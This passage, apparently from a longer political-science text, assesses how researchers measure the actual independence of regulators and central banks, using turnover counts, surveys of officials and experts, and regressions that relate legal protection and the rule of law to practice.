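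An agency that has seen few changes of government may have a VUL of zero only because new governments have had few chances to replace its head. These cases are a large part of why TOR and VUL are only weakly correlated (0.33). Among agencies with a VUL above zero, the correlation is 0.56. Combining the two measures reduces the error in each, but the combined score still averages over an agency's whole life, so an agency that was independent for twenty years and then lost its independence would get a middling score.

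### What the counts pick up

Greece's Hellenic Capital Markets Commission got a new head after only one of five changes of government. After the March 2004 election, the first Karamanlis government replaced the entire board and appointed Alexis Pilavios as chief executive. Prosecutors soon brought a negligence case against Stavros Thomadakis, who had led the commission under the previous PASOK governments. Hanretty and Koop do not report how the case ended. Thomadakis was married to a minister in the defeated government, so the commission may not have been independent of politicians before 2004 either. One change in five gives a VUL of 0.20, the same score the commission would have had if one head had retired on schedule just after an election.

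Svein Aasmundstad, director-general of Norway's financial regulator, left in May 1992 after a dispute with the agency's board and the Ministry of Finance. According to a later director-general, Aasmundstad's successor took over only after parliament had reaffirmed that the agency was "an independent and strengthened organisation for financial supervision". The departure raises the agency's turnover rate (TOR) and so lowers its independence score, even though the dispute may have left the agency better protected.

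Few of the heads in the sample were clearly dismissed. Most who were in trouble resigned first, so a count of formal dismissals would miss them. TOR includes these resignations, but also every retirement and move to a better job. VUL is more selective, but its six-month window is short. Steen Gade resigned as head of Denmark's environment agency two years after a centre-right government took office, believing that it wanted to deprive environmental work of funding. His departure counts towards TOR but not VUL.

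By far the most common political exit in the data was a government's decision not to reappoint someone. Britain's Labour government came to power in 1997 and declined to reappoint several regulators when their terms ended about three years later, including Bridgeman, the head of the Office of Fair Trading. The Financial Times reported that some people thought he had lost the job for refusing politically inspired demands for inquiries, while others thought he was not up to it. In Portugal, the government did not reappoint Abel Mateus, chairman of the competition authority, who had argued with ministers over his aggressive antitrust measures against former state-owned utilities. These departures look routine in a list of dates because they came at the end of a term, and only the press coverage suggests they were political.

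### The obedient head

An agency head who lasts ten years may be strong enough to resist ministers, or may never have done anything they objected to. Both cases produce the same turnover data, a problem called observational equivalence. To use TOR, Hanretty and Koop have to assume that low turnover is a sign of independence, other things equal.

Cukierman and colleagues did not treat low turnover as a sign of independence in every country they studied. Iceland had the lowest turnover, with one change of central bank governor in 29 years. They thought its governors, and those of Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, had probably kept their jobs so long because they were relatively subservient.

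Hanretty and Koop reply that very long tenures are rare among regulators. Only 26 of their 321 heads served for twelve years or more, and 18 of those worked at agencies with a VUL of zero. They also examined the biographies of long-serving heads. Jens Kampmann, a former Social Democrat, ran Denmark's environmental regulator from 1978 to 1990, mostly under Conservative-led governments. In Sweden, Valfrid Paulsson, the longest-serving head in the sample, successfully opposed a plan by Olof Palme's Social Democratic government to dam a river, and later served under two conservative governments. Sir Gordon Borrie led Britain's Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, many of them under the Conservatives, but later sat in the House of Lords as a Labour peer.

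These biographies are good evidence that the three men were not controlled by one party. They are weaker evidence against the kind of obedience that matters most here, because a head who does whatever the current minister wants can also survive several changes of government. Paulsson's fight over the river is evidence against such obedience, but only in his case. An obedient head also need not stay for twelve years. The average turnover rate implies a tenure of about five years, so a head who quietly complied for one full term would look ordinary.

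The other reply is that TOR has a correlation of 0.67 with Maggetti's earlier measure of actual independence, the percentage of heads who left before completing two-thirds of their term. Hanretty and Koop also found almost no correlation (−0.08) between TOR and the average turnover of chief executives in each country. Both results suggest that TOR reflects early exits from regulators, and not just national habits about how long people stay in top jobs. But the correlation with Maggetti's measure doesn't help to distinguish a head who resists from one who obeys, because a head who obeys and serves out her term looks independent on his measure too. Low turnover is therefore much harder to interpret than high turnover, which is a useful warning sign.

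TOR also may not suit Western Europe. No industrial country in the 1992 study had an average turnover above 0.2, and Cukierman and colleagues concluded that the rates probably revealed little about differences within that group. Western European regulators average 0.19, just below the range where Cukierman and colleagues expected turnover to start to matter. Individual regulators range from 0.05 to 0.73, a wider spread than among the industrial countries' central banks, so TOR can still identify the worst cases. It is less convincing for ranking an agency whose heads last six years against one whose heads last nine.

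The turnover rate (TOR) should be more informative where turnover is higher. More than half of the developing countries in the 1992 study had rates above 0.2, and Brazil's was 0.68. Montoya and Trillas (2009) and Jordana and Ramió (2010) applied the central bank proxies to regulators in Latin America. According to Hanretty and Koop, Jordana and Ramió found that regulators there were on average less independent than those in Western Europe.

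### Swedish agency heads after a change of government

*The Political Dynamics of Bureaucratic Turnover* (Dahlström and Holmgren) traced the careers of all the agency heads in the Swedish executive from 1960 to 2014 and found that they were considerably more likely to leave after power passed from one political side to the other. This happened even though Swedish agency heads serve fixed terms and the constitution protects their power to make decisions. The database that grew out of this work, made public in *Swedish Agency Head Dataset* (Dahlström, Holmgren and colleagues, 2018), contains 664 agencies of all kinds, so the finding is not specific to regulators.

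This is a much clearer effect than the average VUL in Western Europe would suggest. The results are compatible because the Swedish study looked at partisan shifts in government, whereas VUL also counts elections that did not change the government. The methods differ too. Bach and Wegrich (2020), in *Politicians and Bureaucrats in Executive Government*, mention event-history analysis as one technique for studying how top officials fare when governments change. It estimates the chance that an official still in office will leave in a given period, and compares periods after a change of government with other periods. It can use every date in a career and account for how much of a term has passed. Dahlström and Holmgren also adjusted for the heads' backgrounds, such as a career in academia.

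Their explanation is that a new government with different aims looks for different people, and some heads would rather not serve it. A head who leaves because she dislikes the new policy may not have been threatened. Yet if the government replaces her with someone who shares its views, it may get the decisions it wants without interfering. It is then doubtful whether the agency meets Gilardi and Maggetti's first condition for independence, that it forms its own preferences, even though nobody has broken a rule.

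### Why central bank governors leave

Central bank researchers have since become more sceptical of TOR. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007), used data on governors' terms in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation itself made a governor more likely to be replaced. Earlier work had used turnover to explain inflation, but once they allowed for causation in the other direction, TOR no longer had a significant effect on inflation. They called it a poor indicator of independence. Sturm and de Haan's *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) had already found that TOR mattered in some regressions, but only when the sample included countries with high inflation. TOR probably has a similar problem when it is applied to regulators. If the head of a financial regulator loses her job after a bank collapses, TOR rises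 whether the government was punishing independence or incompetence.

One remedy is to separate early exits from regular ones. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2010) did this for central bank governors from 1970 to 2005 and found that elections and political instability made governors more likely to leave before their legal term ended. Another is to find out why each governor left. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, did so for 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks from 2000 to 2024. They first set aside changes that followed clear rules and drew no press reports of official displeasure with the old governor or political favour towards the new one. All three then independently read the coverage of the remaining cases. They excluded departures over personal scandals, such as the Swiss governor's resignation in 2012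 over his wife's currency trading, and classified the rest as politically motivated.

This method catches exits that a count of early departures would miss. Raghuram Rajan left India's central bank in 2016, when his three-year term ended. But every governor in the previous two decades had received a two-year extension, and he had faced weeks of public attacks. Bolhuis and colleagues count his exit as political. A drawback is that the results depend on the researchers' judgment and on what journalists found out.

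By their count, 38% of the changes were politically motivated. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. Governors who left in political circumstances had served an average of 3.4 years, against 6.1 years for the others. Central Banking's *European governors serve longest average term length* (2026) gives an average of 5.5 years across 62 central banks. Tenures of 3.4 and 6.1 years correspond to turnover rates of about 0.29 and 0.16, on either side of the threshold that Cukierman and colleagues guessed in 1992. That is encouraging for TOR, but part of the difference comes from the method, because an early departure was one of the researchers' reasons for examining a case. The share of political exits was almost uncorrelated with the central bank's legal independence.

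A governor who gives in to political pressure and stays in office does not show up in a count of departures, even one checked carefully against press reports. *Populism and central bank independence*, by Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, covers about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. When populism rose within a country, the central bank's legal independence tended to fall, by about 5 or 12 percentage points depending on the index. Yet populist governments were no more likely than others to replace a governor early. The researchers suggest that dismissing a governor is visible and can alarm investors, and that governments may not need to do it if pressure is enough to change policy.

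In *Populism and Central Bank Independence* (2025), de Haan cites research by Binder in which about 10% of central banks reportedly faced political pressure or interference in an average year, and 39% did at some point. In *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* (2022), Gavin and Manger looked for pressure instead of departures by classifying more than 9,000 analyst reports. Their model predicts that populist politicians will often get their way with a nominally independent central bank without changing its legal status. De Haan summarizes their data as showing that central banks cut interest rates under pressure from highly populist governments, and that inflation rose as a result.

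## Asking experts, staff and regulated firms

If a minister phones a regulator and persuades her to drop an investigation, the regulator knows about the call, her staff may too, and the company under investigation may guess. Researchers therefore also question agency staff, ministries, regulated firms and outside experts. These people can describe informal instructions and cases the agency never opened because everyone knew how the minister would react. But the people with the most knowledge often have reasons to keep quiet, and those who can speak freely may know little beyond what newspapers have reported.

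### Maggetti's sixteen agencies

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, measured the actual independence of 16 regulators in Western Europe and found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for it. He treated independence from politicians and independence from regulated firms as separate dimensions. Gilardi and Maggetti list seven indicators for politicians:

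- how often people move between politics and the agency
- how often the agency and politicians are in contact
- how much politicians influence the agency's budget
- how much they influence its internal organization
- whether nominations are partisan
- how vulnerable the agency's leaders are to political change
- how much outsiders influence the regulation itself.

The list for firms also covers job moves, contacts and influence on regulation. It adds whether the agency has an adequate budget and organization, and what professional work its chair and board members do. Much of this depends on the agencies' own accounts. *A social network-based approach to assess de facto independence of regulatory agencies* (Ingold, Varone and Stokman, 2013) describes this line of research as combining regulatory practices with the regulator's self-evaluation.

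Maggetti converted the indicators into scores on an ordinal scale, which ranks agencies without assuming equal steps between ranks. He scored each agency twice on each dimension, once for whether it forms its own preferences and once for whether it can act on them, then combined the two scores. In his fuzzy-set analysis, an agency can partly belong to the group of "independent agencies", with 0 meaning fully outside and 1 fully inside.

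This method covers much more than turnover does. The early exits that Hanretty and Koop compared with TOR relate only to political vulnerability, one of the seven indicators. But some of the other indicators are ambiguous. A regulator who talks to the ministry every week may be taking orders or explaining why she won't follow them. The method is also laborious. Hanretty and Koop thought it "exceedingly complex" to produce comparable measures of this kind for enough agencies to allow statistical analysis, so they used early departures instead for their 87 agencies.

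### Who influences whom

Ingold and colleagues studied ComCom, the commission that regulates telecoms in Switzerland. They wanted more than the regulator's own account, so they also questioned the organizations around it. They used the legislation and expert interviews to list 38 organizations, including parliamentary committees, phone companies, courts and other regulators. They sent questionnaires to 31 of these and got 25 replies. Each respondent named the organizations that affected its decisions and those whose decisions it affected, so in principle both sides could confirm every link.

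Respondents also said which organizations were important. An organization's reputation is the share of respondents who named it, and it determines how much each link counts. If i influences j, then i's share of the influence on j is

wᵢⱼ = rᵢ / (sum of the reputations of everyone who influences j, including j itself)

where rᵢ is the reputation of i. With the numbers from Ingold and colleagues' own example, suppose the Grid Commission has a reputation of 0.8. A ministry (0.6), a parliamentary committee (0.5) and a power company (0.2) all influence it. The reputations add up to 2.1, so the Commission has 0.8/2.1, or 38%, of the influence over its own decisions. The other three share the remaining 62%, which is the constraint on the Commission. If the Commission's shares of influence over other organizations add up to 0.75, its net independence is 0.75 − 0.62 = 0.13.

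For ComCom the results were as follows.

| Group | ComCom's impact on the group | Group's constraint on ComCom | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, ministry and parliament | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Phone companies | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Other regulators and courts | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| Total | 1.38 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

The most useful finding is that other regulators and courts act as a constraint, because Gilardi's index leaves this out. Respondents also rated the two parliamentary committees as important more often (88% and 76%) than the government (64%), so a study of ministers alone would miss part of the political pressure.

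The net score is a poor measure of independence, however, because it adds impact and so counts power as independence. Hanretty and Koop found the same mistake in Gilardi's index. More than half of ComCom's impact is on phone companies, and a regulator is supposed to affect the companies it regulates. Impact also has no upper limit, whereas the constraint cannot exceed 1. A regulator with a reputation of 0.5, influenced by five political bodies with reputations of 0.9 each, would have only a tenth of the influence over its own decisions. But if it were also the only outside influence on ten small firms with reputations of 0.1 each, its impact would be about 8.3 and its net independence about 7.4. For independence from politicians, the 0.28 in the first row of the table is a better guide than the total.

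The reputation figures are a little uncertain because Ingold and colleagues describe the survey question in two ways. They write that respondents picked the three most important organizations, but elsewhere that respondents were asked which ones were "very important". The published percentages for ComCom and 16 other organizations add up to 780%, or nearly eight names per respondent, so respondents cannot have been limited to three.

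### A scorecard for media regulators

The INDIREG project, which the Hans Bredow Institute and four partners carried out for the European Commission, assesses where outsiders could influence a media regulator rather than how independent the regulator is. Irion and Ledger (2013), in *Measuring independence*, set out its 42 questions about the law and 36 about practice, which fall under the same five headings. Questions about past events cover the previous five years. The table paraphrases one or two questions from each group.

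| Heading | Law | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Status and powers | Can anyone except a court give the regulator instructions? | Has anyone except a court done so in an individual case? |
| Financial autonomy | Who determines the budget? | Has the budget been sufficient and stable? |
| Decision-makers | On what grounds can members be dismissed? | Has anyone resigned early under political pressure? |
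| Knowledge | Must board members have professional expertise? | Do they have enough? |
| Accountability and transparency | Must the regulator publish its decisions? | Does it publish them, with reasons? |

Each answer scores from 0 (a likely route of influence) to 1 (a strong safeguard). Evaluators multiply the score by a low, medium or high weight that the project fixed in advance, and express the total under each heading as a share of the points available. They then plot the legal and practical scores as overlapping spider charts to show any gap between law and practice. Under the fifth heading, a high score instead means that the public and parliament can check the regulator.

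This design identifies particular weaknesses better than a single score does. But the question about instructions in individual cases works only if the evaluator hears about the instructions. Irion and Ledger also accept that regulators may adjust in advance to controls that politicians never use.

INDIREG tested the scorecard on eight countries and discussed surprising results with three or four more experts in each country. In most cases regulators were more independent in law than in practice, though for some the reverse was true. Irion and Ledger warn that different people can score the same regulator differently, and recommend that a panel of people with varied interests do the scoring.

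Regulators have mostly used the scorecard on themselves. Of the sixteen that answered a follow-up survey in 2013, twelve had done so, and none knew of an outsider who had applied it to a regulator. Several had cited the study's results to defend themselves against possible interference. That is a good use for the scorecard, but it also gives a regulator a reason to choose its answers with politicians in mind. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, has surveyed regulators about their legal protection and their everyday dealings with government and industry, but this work has the same problem because it relies heavily on what public bodies report about themselves.

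### What American officials say

The largest surveys of government officials about agency politics come from the United States. *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill* (Richardson, Clinton and Lewis 2017) uses a 2014 survey of political appointees and senior career officials, to which 3,551 of 14,698 people replied. A random subset rated how agencies tended to lean under presidents of both parties, from 1 (liberal) to 5 (conservative). The ratings produced estimates of the political reputations of 165 agencies. They don't measure independence, because an agency with a strong political lean may be very independent, but the surveys show how to measure something that only officials can see.

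Other studies address independence more directly. Lewis and Richardson (2022) used surveys from two presidencies to study when political appointees do what the president wants. They found that the president's choices and the agency's design and culture all mattered. Devins and Lewis (2023), in *The Independent Agency Myth*, compared independent agencies with ordinary ones using the 2014 survey and another from 2020. According to a review in Jotwell, the two surveys covered 554 appointees and 4,776 career executives. Devins and Lewis conclude that Republicans are wrong to see independent agencies as incompatible with presidential control, and that Democrats are wrong to defend the agencies' expertise and influence reflexively.

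*Inside the Administrative State* surveyed agency officials about the White House's role in their decisions and found it more complex and less positive than earlier accounts had acknowledged. Officials who had served under different presidents gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that they were just complaining about one president.

Survey questions about "pressure" can be too vague to be useful. i360Gov's *Nearly half of federal execs with workforce issues point to political pressure* summarizes a 2020 survey in which more than four in ten of the executives who thought their workforces inadequate cited political pressure as a reason. They could have meant a White House order, a hostile committee in Congress or a hiring freeze.

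### Why the answers can mislead

Agency staff have a reason to overstate their autonomy, since few people like to admit that they take orders. Richardson and colleagues distrusted self-reports of skill for a similar reason, and asked officials to rate other agencies instead. Some Swiss regulators belong to a ministry for administrative purposes, and they told evaluators from Parliamentary Control of the Administration that this was "less problematic in practice than in theory" (*Evaluation of the independence of supervisory and regulatory authorities*, 2015). They may be right, and the evaluators, who also spoke to ministries and regulated firms, found no major difficulties, but a regulator that had grown used to its ministry's influence would probably have said the same.

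Staff can also exaggerate interference. In separate work on American civil servants, Richardson found that those who disagreed with their agency's political appointees about policy were more likely to see the agency as politicized. Appointees may interfere more with people who disagree with them, or those people may judge the same behavior more harshly. Richardson also found that civil servants who saw politicization were more likely to leave. A later survey would then mainly reach those who had noticed less of it or minded it less, so the agency could seem less politicized only because its critics had left.

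Regulated firms see a regulator's decisions firsthand, but a firm that has lost a case may blame politics. Researchers can guard against this by asking several groups. Irion and Ledger describe a study by Hanretty, Larouche and Reindl in which other regulators, regulated firms and academics all rated the quality of regulators in five countries, with statistical corrections for bias.

Outside experts have less at stake, but they may fill gaps in their knowledge with guesses. Richardson and colleagues give the example of an expert who has never dealt with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and rates it as conservative because its name contains the word "defense". An expert on regulators may rate an agency's actual independence by reading its statute, or assume that a Scandinavian regulator must be independent. In the INDIREG trial, the scorecard flagged a risk at Ofcom, the British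 media regulator, because a minister appoints its board. The experts saw no real concern, but the argument for discounting the risk relied on other written rules, the Nolan principles on public appointments.

This is a serious problem for anyone testing whether law affects practice. Suppose law and practice are unrelated and have equal variance across agencies, but each expert's rating equals the agency's true independence in practice plus half its legal score. The ratings will then have a correlation of 0.45 with the legal scores, entirely because of how the experts rate agencies.

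Fear is harder to detect, because a frightened official may give the same answer as a contented one. Suppose that 60% of officials in a repressive country have seen interference but only 25% of those admit it, while in a freer country 20% have seen it and 90% of those admit it. The survey would show 15% in the repressive country and 18% in the freer one, so interference would appear more common in the freer country. Lewis, McCarty and Richardson (2020) promised respondents confidentiality in the *2020 Survey on the Future of Government Service*, but that helps only if officials believe the promise.

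A government can also stop surveying its staff. *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026) reports, citing an anonymous source, that the White House told the federal personnel office to cancel its annual survey of government employees. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan group, ran its own survey in late 2025. By then the administration had virtually closed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so a survey of current staff could reach only the few who remained.

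Even willing respondents may understand the same question differently. Four phone companies appeared to influence ComCom's decisions, but its secretary general explained that it responded to their behavior in the market and not to their opinions, as any competent regulator does. Maggetti (2022) found that some managers of Swiss agencies did not think they answered to their parent ministry. A question about "accountability to the ministry" would therefore mean something different to them than to other managers.

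Surveys can also be biased by who doesn't reply. Hanretty and Koop's survey of statutes had a shortage of replies from poorer countries. This would matter more in a survey about practice, because a researcher can look up a missing statute but not a missing official's experience. The Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions' *Survey on the Future of Government Service* (2015) gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for the 2014 American survey, but that covers only random error, not any bias that arose because about three-quarters of the officials didn't reply. Small interview studies have a similar weakness. For *Who's behind the wheel?*, Antoine (2026) interviewed eleven senior officials to study whether twelve bodies that set rules for the internet are independent of companies. She found interviewees through other interviewees, which is a practical way to reach senior people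 but may miss those who left after a quarrel.

### Correcting for bias

Anchoring vignettes help when people use the same scale differently. The researcher describes an imaginary regulator, for example one whose head gets a weekly call from the minister's office and usually does as it asks. Respondents rate both this regulator and their own from 1 (not independent) to 5 (fully independent). Suppose Anna gives both regulators a 3, while Ben gives the imaginary one a 1 and his own a 2. Ben's regulator has a lower raw score than Anna's, but he rates it as more independent than the imaginary one, while Anna rates hers the same. Vignettes do not correct for flattery or fear, because a respondent may judge the imaginary regulator honestly and then lie about her own.

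Another remedy is to have several people rate each case and estimate how each one uses the scale. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which measures political institutions around the world, does this with a relative of the latent trait model that Hanretty and Koop used for statutes, with raters in place of questions. The model estimates each rater's reliability and her thresholds between one answer and the next, and it gives less weight to raters whose answers fit poorly with the others'. V-Dem also uses anchoring vignettes to make experts on different countries comparable. Richardson and colleagues used a similar model, gave more weight to officials who had worked with an agency, and had every respondent rate the same two agencies as a common reference point.

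Such models can't remove an error that all the raters share. Suppose each rater's own error has a standard deviation of 1 and a shared prejudice adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of five raters then has an error of about 0.67. With a hundred raters it is still 0.51, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the prejudice.

Comparing ratings with behavior can reveal errors that raters share. The officials' ratings in Richardson and colleagues' study correlated at 0.88 with outside experts' ratings, but at only 0.48 with a measure based on civil servants' political donations. Donations may be a poor guide to how an agency leans, or officials and experts may both be relying partly on the agency's reputation. Maggetti combined surveys with documents to trace how central regulators were to six revisions of the laws that governed their work. Ingold and colleagues'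 respondents reported that Switzerland's competition authority constrained ComCom, and the authority had blocked a merger of two phone companies that ComCom wanted. Researchers could check that report against events because the disagreement was public, but they could not check a report of a minister's private call in the same way.

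## How closely practice follows the law, and what predicts the difference

The best available estimate is that strong legal protection makes a regulator a little more independent in practice, but that general respect for law in its country matters more. Researchers disagree about even this small effect. Maggetti found that legal protection was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence among 16 regulators. That is compatible with Hanretty and Koop's finding of a significant effect among 87 regulators, although the raw correlation between legal and actual independence in their data is only 0.03.

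### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis, which checks whether agencies with strong legal protection are always independent (sufficiency) and whether independent agencies always have strong legal protection (necessity). A regression would instead estimate how much independence rises, on average, when legal protection does. In fuzzy-set analysis, each agency gets a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs to the set of independent agencies, and a similar score for each condition, such as strong legal protection. A condition is sufficient if every agency's independence score is at least as high as its score on the condition, and necessary if every agency's independence score is no higher than its score on the condition.

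Take three invented agencies from different countries:

| Agency | Strong legal protection | Many veto players | Old agency | Independent in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Agency B has a strong statute and little independence, so legal protection is not sufficient. Agency C is independent despite a weak statute, so legal protection is not necessary either. Real cases rarely fit a rule perfectly, and researchers measure how close they come. For sufficiency the formula is

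consistency = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ xᵢ

where xᵢ is agency i's score on the condition and yᵢ is its score on independence. For legal protection this gives (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3) / (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.3) = 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.8. To test necessity they divide by the sum of the y scores, which also gives 0.70 here, against a usual standard of 0.9.

Conditions can also be combined. An agency's score for "strong legal protection and many veto players" is the lower of its scores for the two conditions, so the three agencies get 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. No agency's combined score is higher than its independence score, so the combination is sufficient even though legal protection alone is not. Age is also sufficient.

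Maggetti found that legal protection was neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency's actual independence from politicians. According to Gilardi and Maggetti, agencies with high actual independence tended either to be old or to combine strong legal protection with several veto players. Legal protection can therefore still help, as part of one of these two routes to independence.

Sixteen agencies are too few to settle much. Maggetti considered at least five conditions (legal protection, age, membership of European networks, veto players, and how far business and government coordinate the economy). Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, so at least half the combinations had no agency. In Gilardi and Maggetti's linear regression on 16 regulators, actual independence rose by 0.37 for each point of legal independence, with a standard error of 0.43. The 95%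 confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 1.29, which includes both no relationship and a one-to-one relationship.

### The 87 regulators

Hanretty and Koop's main regression, which covers 87 agencies in 17 countries and uses their departure-based score for actual independence, is roughly

actual independence = country level + 1.12 × legal protection + 1.40 × rule of law + 0.17 × veto players + controls + error

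The regression controls for population, income per head, how much politicians care about the policy area, and coordination of the economy. It is multilevel, meaning that each country can have its own starting level. Agencies in the same country share politicians, courts and habits, so treating them as unrelated would overstate the amount of evidence.

The three coefficients are in different units. Multiplying each by the standard deviation of its predictor makes them comparable, since it gives the effect of a typical difference between agencies. Hanretty and Koop also ran separate regressions for the turnover rate (TOR) and political vulnerability (VUL). The last two columns use these to show what would happen to an average agency, where heads now last 5.3 years and 9% of government changes are soon followed by a new head.

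| Increase of one standard deviation in | Coefficient (standard error) | Standard deviation | Effect on actual independence | Average tenure of heads | Government changes followed by a new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | 1.118 (0.340) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 6.0 years | 5% |
| Veto players | 0.171 (0.063) | 1.40 | 0.24 | 5.4 years | 3% |
| Rule of law | 1.400 (0.218) | 0.40 | 0.56 | 7.8 years | under 1% |

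A standard deviation in the rule of law is about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom. Legal protection and veto players have practically equal effects (0.25 and 0.24), although Hanretty and Koop write that legal protection has the bigger one. In their reduced model, which leaves out the controls, veto players have the larger effect (0.28 against 0.23).

The effect of the statute is modest even at the extremes. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, scores almost 2.25 units higher on actual independence than Greece's Hellenic Capital Markets Commission. Moving from the weakest statute in the sample to the strongest adds about 1.1 units, or half that gap. Hanretty and Koop estimate that the Greek regulator could overtake BaFin only if Greece gave it the third-strongest statute in the sample and also became as law-abiding as Norway. They are still optimistic, because a parliament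 can rewrite a statute, whereas nobody knows a simple way to improve the rule of law. That is a sensible reason to care about statutes, if the coefficient of 1.1 measures the statute's effect.

### How a correlation of zero became an effect

Hanretty and Koop report in an endnote that the correlation between legal and actual independence is 0.03. The correlations with the separate measures are also weak (0.03 for TOR and −0.08 for VUL). Ranking the 87 agencies by legal independence would therefore reveal almost nothing about which were independent in practice. The effect of legal independence appears only after the regression adjusts for differences between countries.

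A second invented example shows how this can happen.

| Country | Agency | Legal protection | Actual independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rule of law | D | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Strong rule of law | E | 0.4 | 1.22 |
| Weaker rule of law | F | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| Weaker rule of law | G | 0.8 | 1.11 |

Across all four agencies, the correlation between legal and actual independence is exactly zero. Within each country, however, the agency with 0.2 more legal protection has 0.22 more actual independence, a slope of 1.1. The two effects cancel out because the country with the weaker rule of law has stronger statutes. With Hanretty and Koop's coefficients, this example requires a difference in the rule of law of about 0.4, or one standard deviation, which is not extreme.

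In the real data, the raw correlation corresponds to a slope of only about 0.11. The regression slope could be as high as 1.12 if countries with a strong rule of law and many veto players have generally given their regulators weaker statutes. There is some evidence that they have. Gilardi found weaker protection where there were many veto players, and much lower scores in Germany and Austria than in Italy, which has a weaker rule of law. Ireland is an exception, with strong statutes and a strong rule of law. The pattern makes sense if governments that investors already trust have less need to limit their own control over regulators.

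This account is plausible, but it relies heavily on having the right controls. The sample covers only 17 countries, so it has only 17 values for the rule of law, however many agencies it contains. If law-abiding countries also have, for example, a more professional civil service, the regression may misestimate the effect of the rule of law, which would also shift the estimate for legal protection. Comparing agencies only with others in the same country, where the rule of law is identical, would be more convincing, but Hanretty and Koop's article does not include that test.

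### How firm the result is

The effect of legal protection is significant at the 1% level with VUL's usual six-month window, but the p-value rises to slightly above 0.10 with a nine- or twelve-month window. The strength of the evidence therefore depends partly on how soon after an election a small number of people left.

The effect did hold in other checks, when Hanretty and Koop used only the years from 1990 to 2010, replaced the World Bank's rule-of-law indicator with one from Freedom House, or switched to an ordinary regression with standard errors adjusted for country.

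Part of the relationship could be mechanical, since long statutory terms tend to produce low turnover even if no minister ever wanted to remove anyone. Hanretty and Koop reply that only a few of their legal questions concern the appointment and dismissal of heads, and that many heads left before their terms ended. This reply is a little weak because questions about terms and reappointment have some of the highest weights in their index. But a ban on reappointment, which is scored as stronger protection, raises turnover by forcing heads out on schedule. The net bias could therefore go in either direction.

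The timing is a more serious problem. Hanretty and Koop compared statutes as they stood in the early 2000s with departures that in most cases went back to the agency's founding, so a dismissal in 1985 may count against a law passed in 1995. Because the data are a single cross-section, they also cannot show whether the legal protection or the government's behavior came first. In Norway, for example, parliament reaffirmed the independence of the financial regulator after its head had left in a dispute with the ministry. The correlation will understate the effect of laws if interference often leads to stronger legal protection, and overstate it if governments that already leave their regulators alone are more willing to write that independence into law.

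### The rule of law and veto players

The World Bank's indicator combines 77 others from 31 sources, so "the rule of law" in these results means something like a country's general reputation for obeying rules. It predicts well but explains little about what restrains a particular minister, who may fear losing in court, bad press or the disapproval of colleagues. The indicator cannot separate these motives. Hanretty and Koop point out that the lower independence of Latin American regulators is consistent with the weaker rule of law there, but the two regions differ in many other ways.

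Veto players made almost no difference to how long agency heads lasted overall, but in countries with more of them, a change of government was less likely to be followed by a new head. Coalition partners may be blocking one another from punishing the regulator, as Hanretty and Koop expected, or changes of government may be less complete in those countries. If one small party leaves a four-party coalition, Hanretty and Koop count a new government, even though three of the four parties that chose the regulator's head are still in office and have little reason to replace her.

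Both studies of regulators find that veto players matter, but they differ on how. Maggetti finds that veto players increase actual independence in combination with a strong statute, whereas Hanretty and Koop's model adds the effect of veto players to that of the statute. If Maggetti is right, a new law should increase actual independence more in a country with a fragile coalition than in one where a single party controls everything, and Hanretty and Koop's estimate of 1.1 for the law's effect is an average over both kinds of country.

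### Age, networks and political attention

Maggetti found that older agencies tended to be more independent from politicians, which fits theories that agencies gradually free themselves from the governments that created them. Hanretty and Koop also tested age, but dropped it after finding no significant effect.

The most important limitation is that Hanretty and Koop's measure averages over an agency's whole life. Suppose independence rises by 0.02 units a year. A 40-year-old agency will then be 0.6 units more independent today than a 10-year-old one, but its lifetime average will be only 0.3 units higher because it includes the less independent early years. Young agencies are also more likely to have a VUL of zero just because they have seen few changes of government. Hanretty and Koop accept that their data do not allow a proper test of how independence changes with age.

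The methods also differ. In Maggetti's sense, age can be sufficient for independence if nearly all old agencies are independent while young ones vary. A regression on the same data may show independence rising only slightly with age. His indicators also include contacts with politicians and influence over the agency's budget, which could improve with age even if the heads of older agencies leave as often as those of younger ones.

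But Maggetti's result may partly reflect which agencies survive, since governments can abolish agencies they dislike. The agencies that last are the ones politicians tolerated, so a study of survivors would find old agencies secure even if no agency ever became more secure. Agencies also disappear for other reasons. Gilardi and Maggetti describe Britain's Financial Services Authority as independent in both law and practice, yet the government broke it up after the financial crisis, when critics blamed its light-touch approach. Only data that follow agencies from their creation, including those later abolished, could show whether agencies become more secure with age.

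In Maggetti's study, the agencies that took part most intensely in European networks of regulators were the most independent of the firms they regulated. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that networks supply expertise, information and allies. Those would also be useful against ministers, but this result concerns only firms. The link may also arise because confident, well-staffed agencies are more likely to take part. In her 2026 study of twelve internet bodies, Antoine argues that a body's age works together with formal rules, media attention and the complexity of the policy to affect its autonomy from companies.

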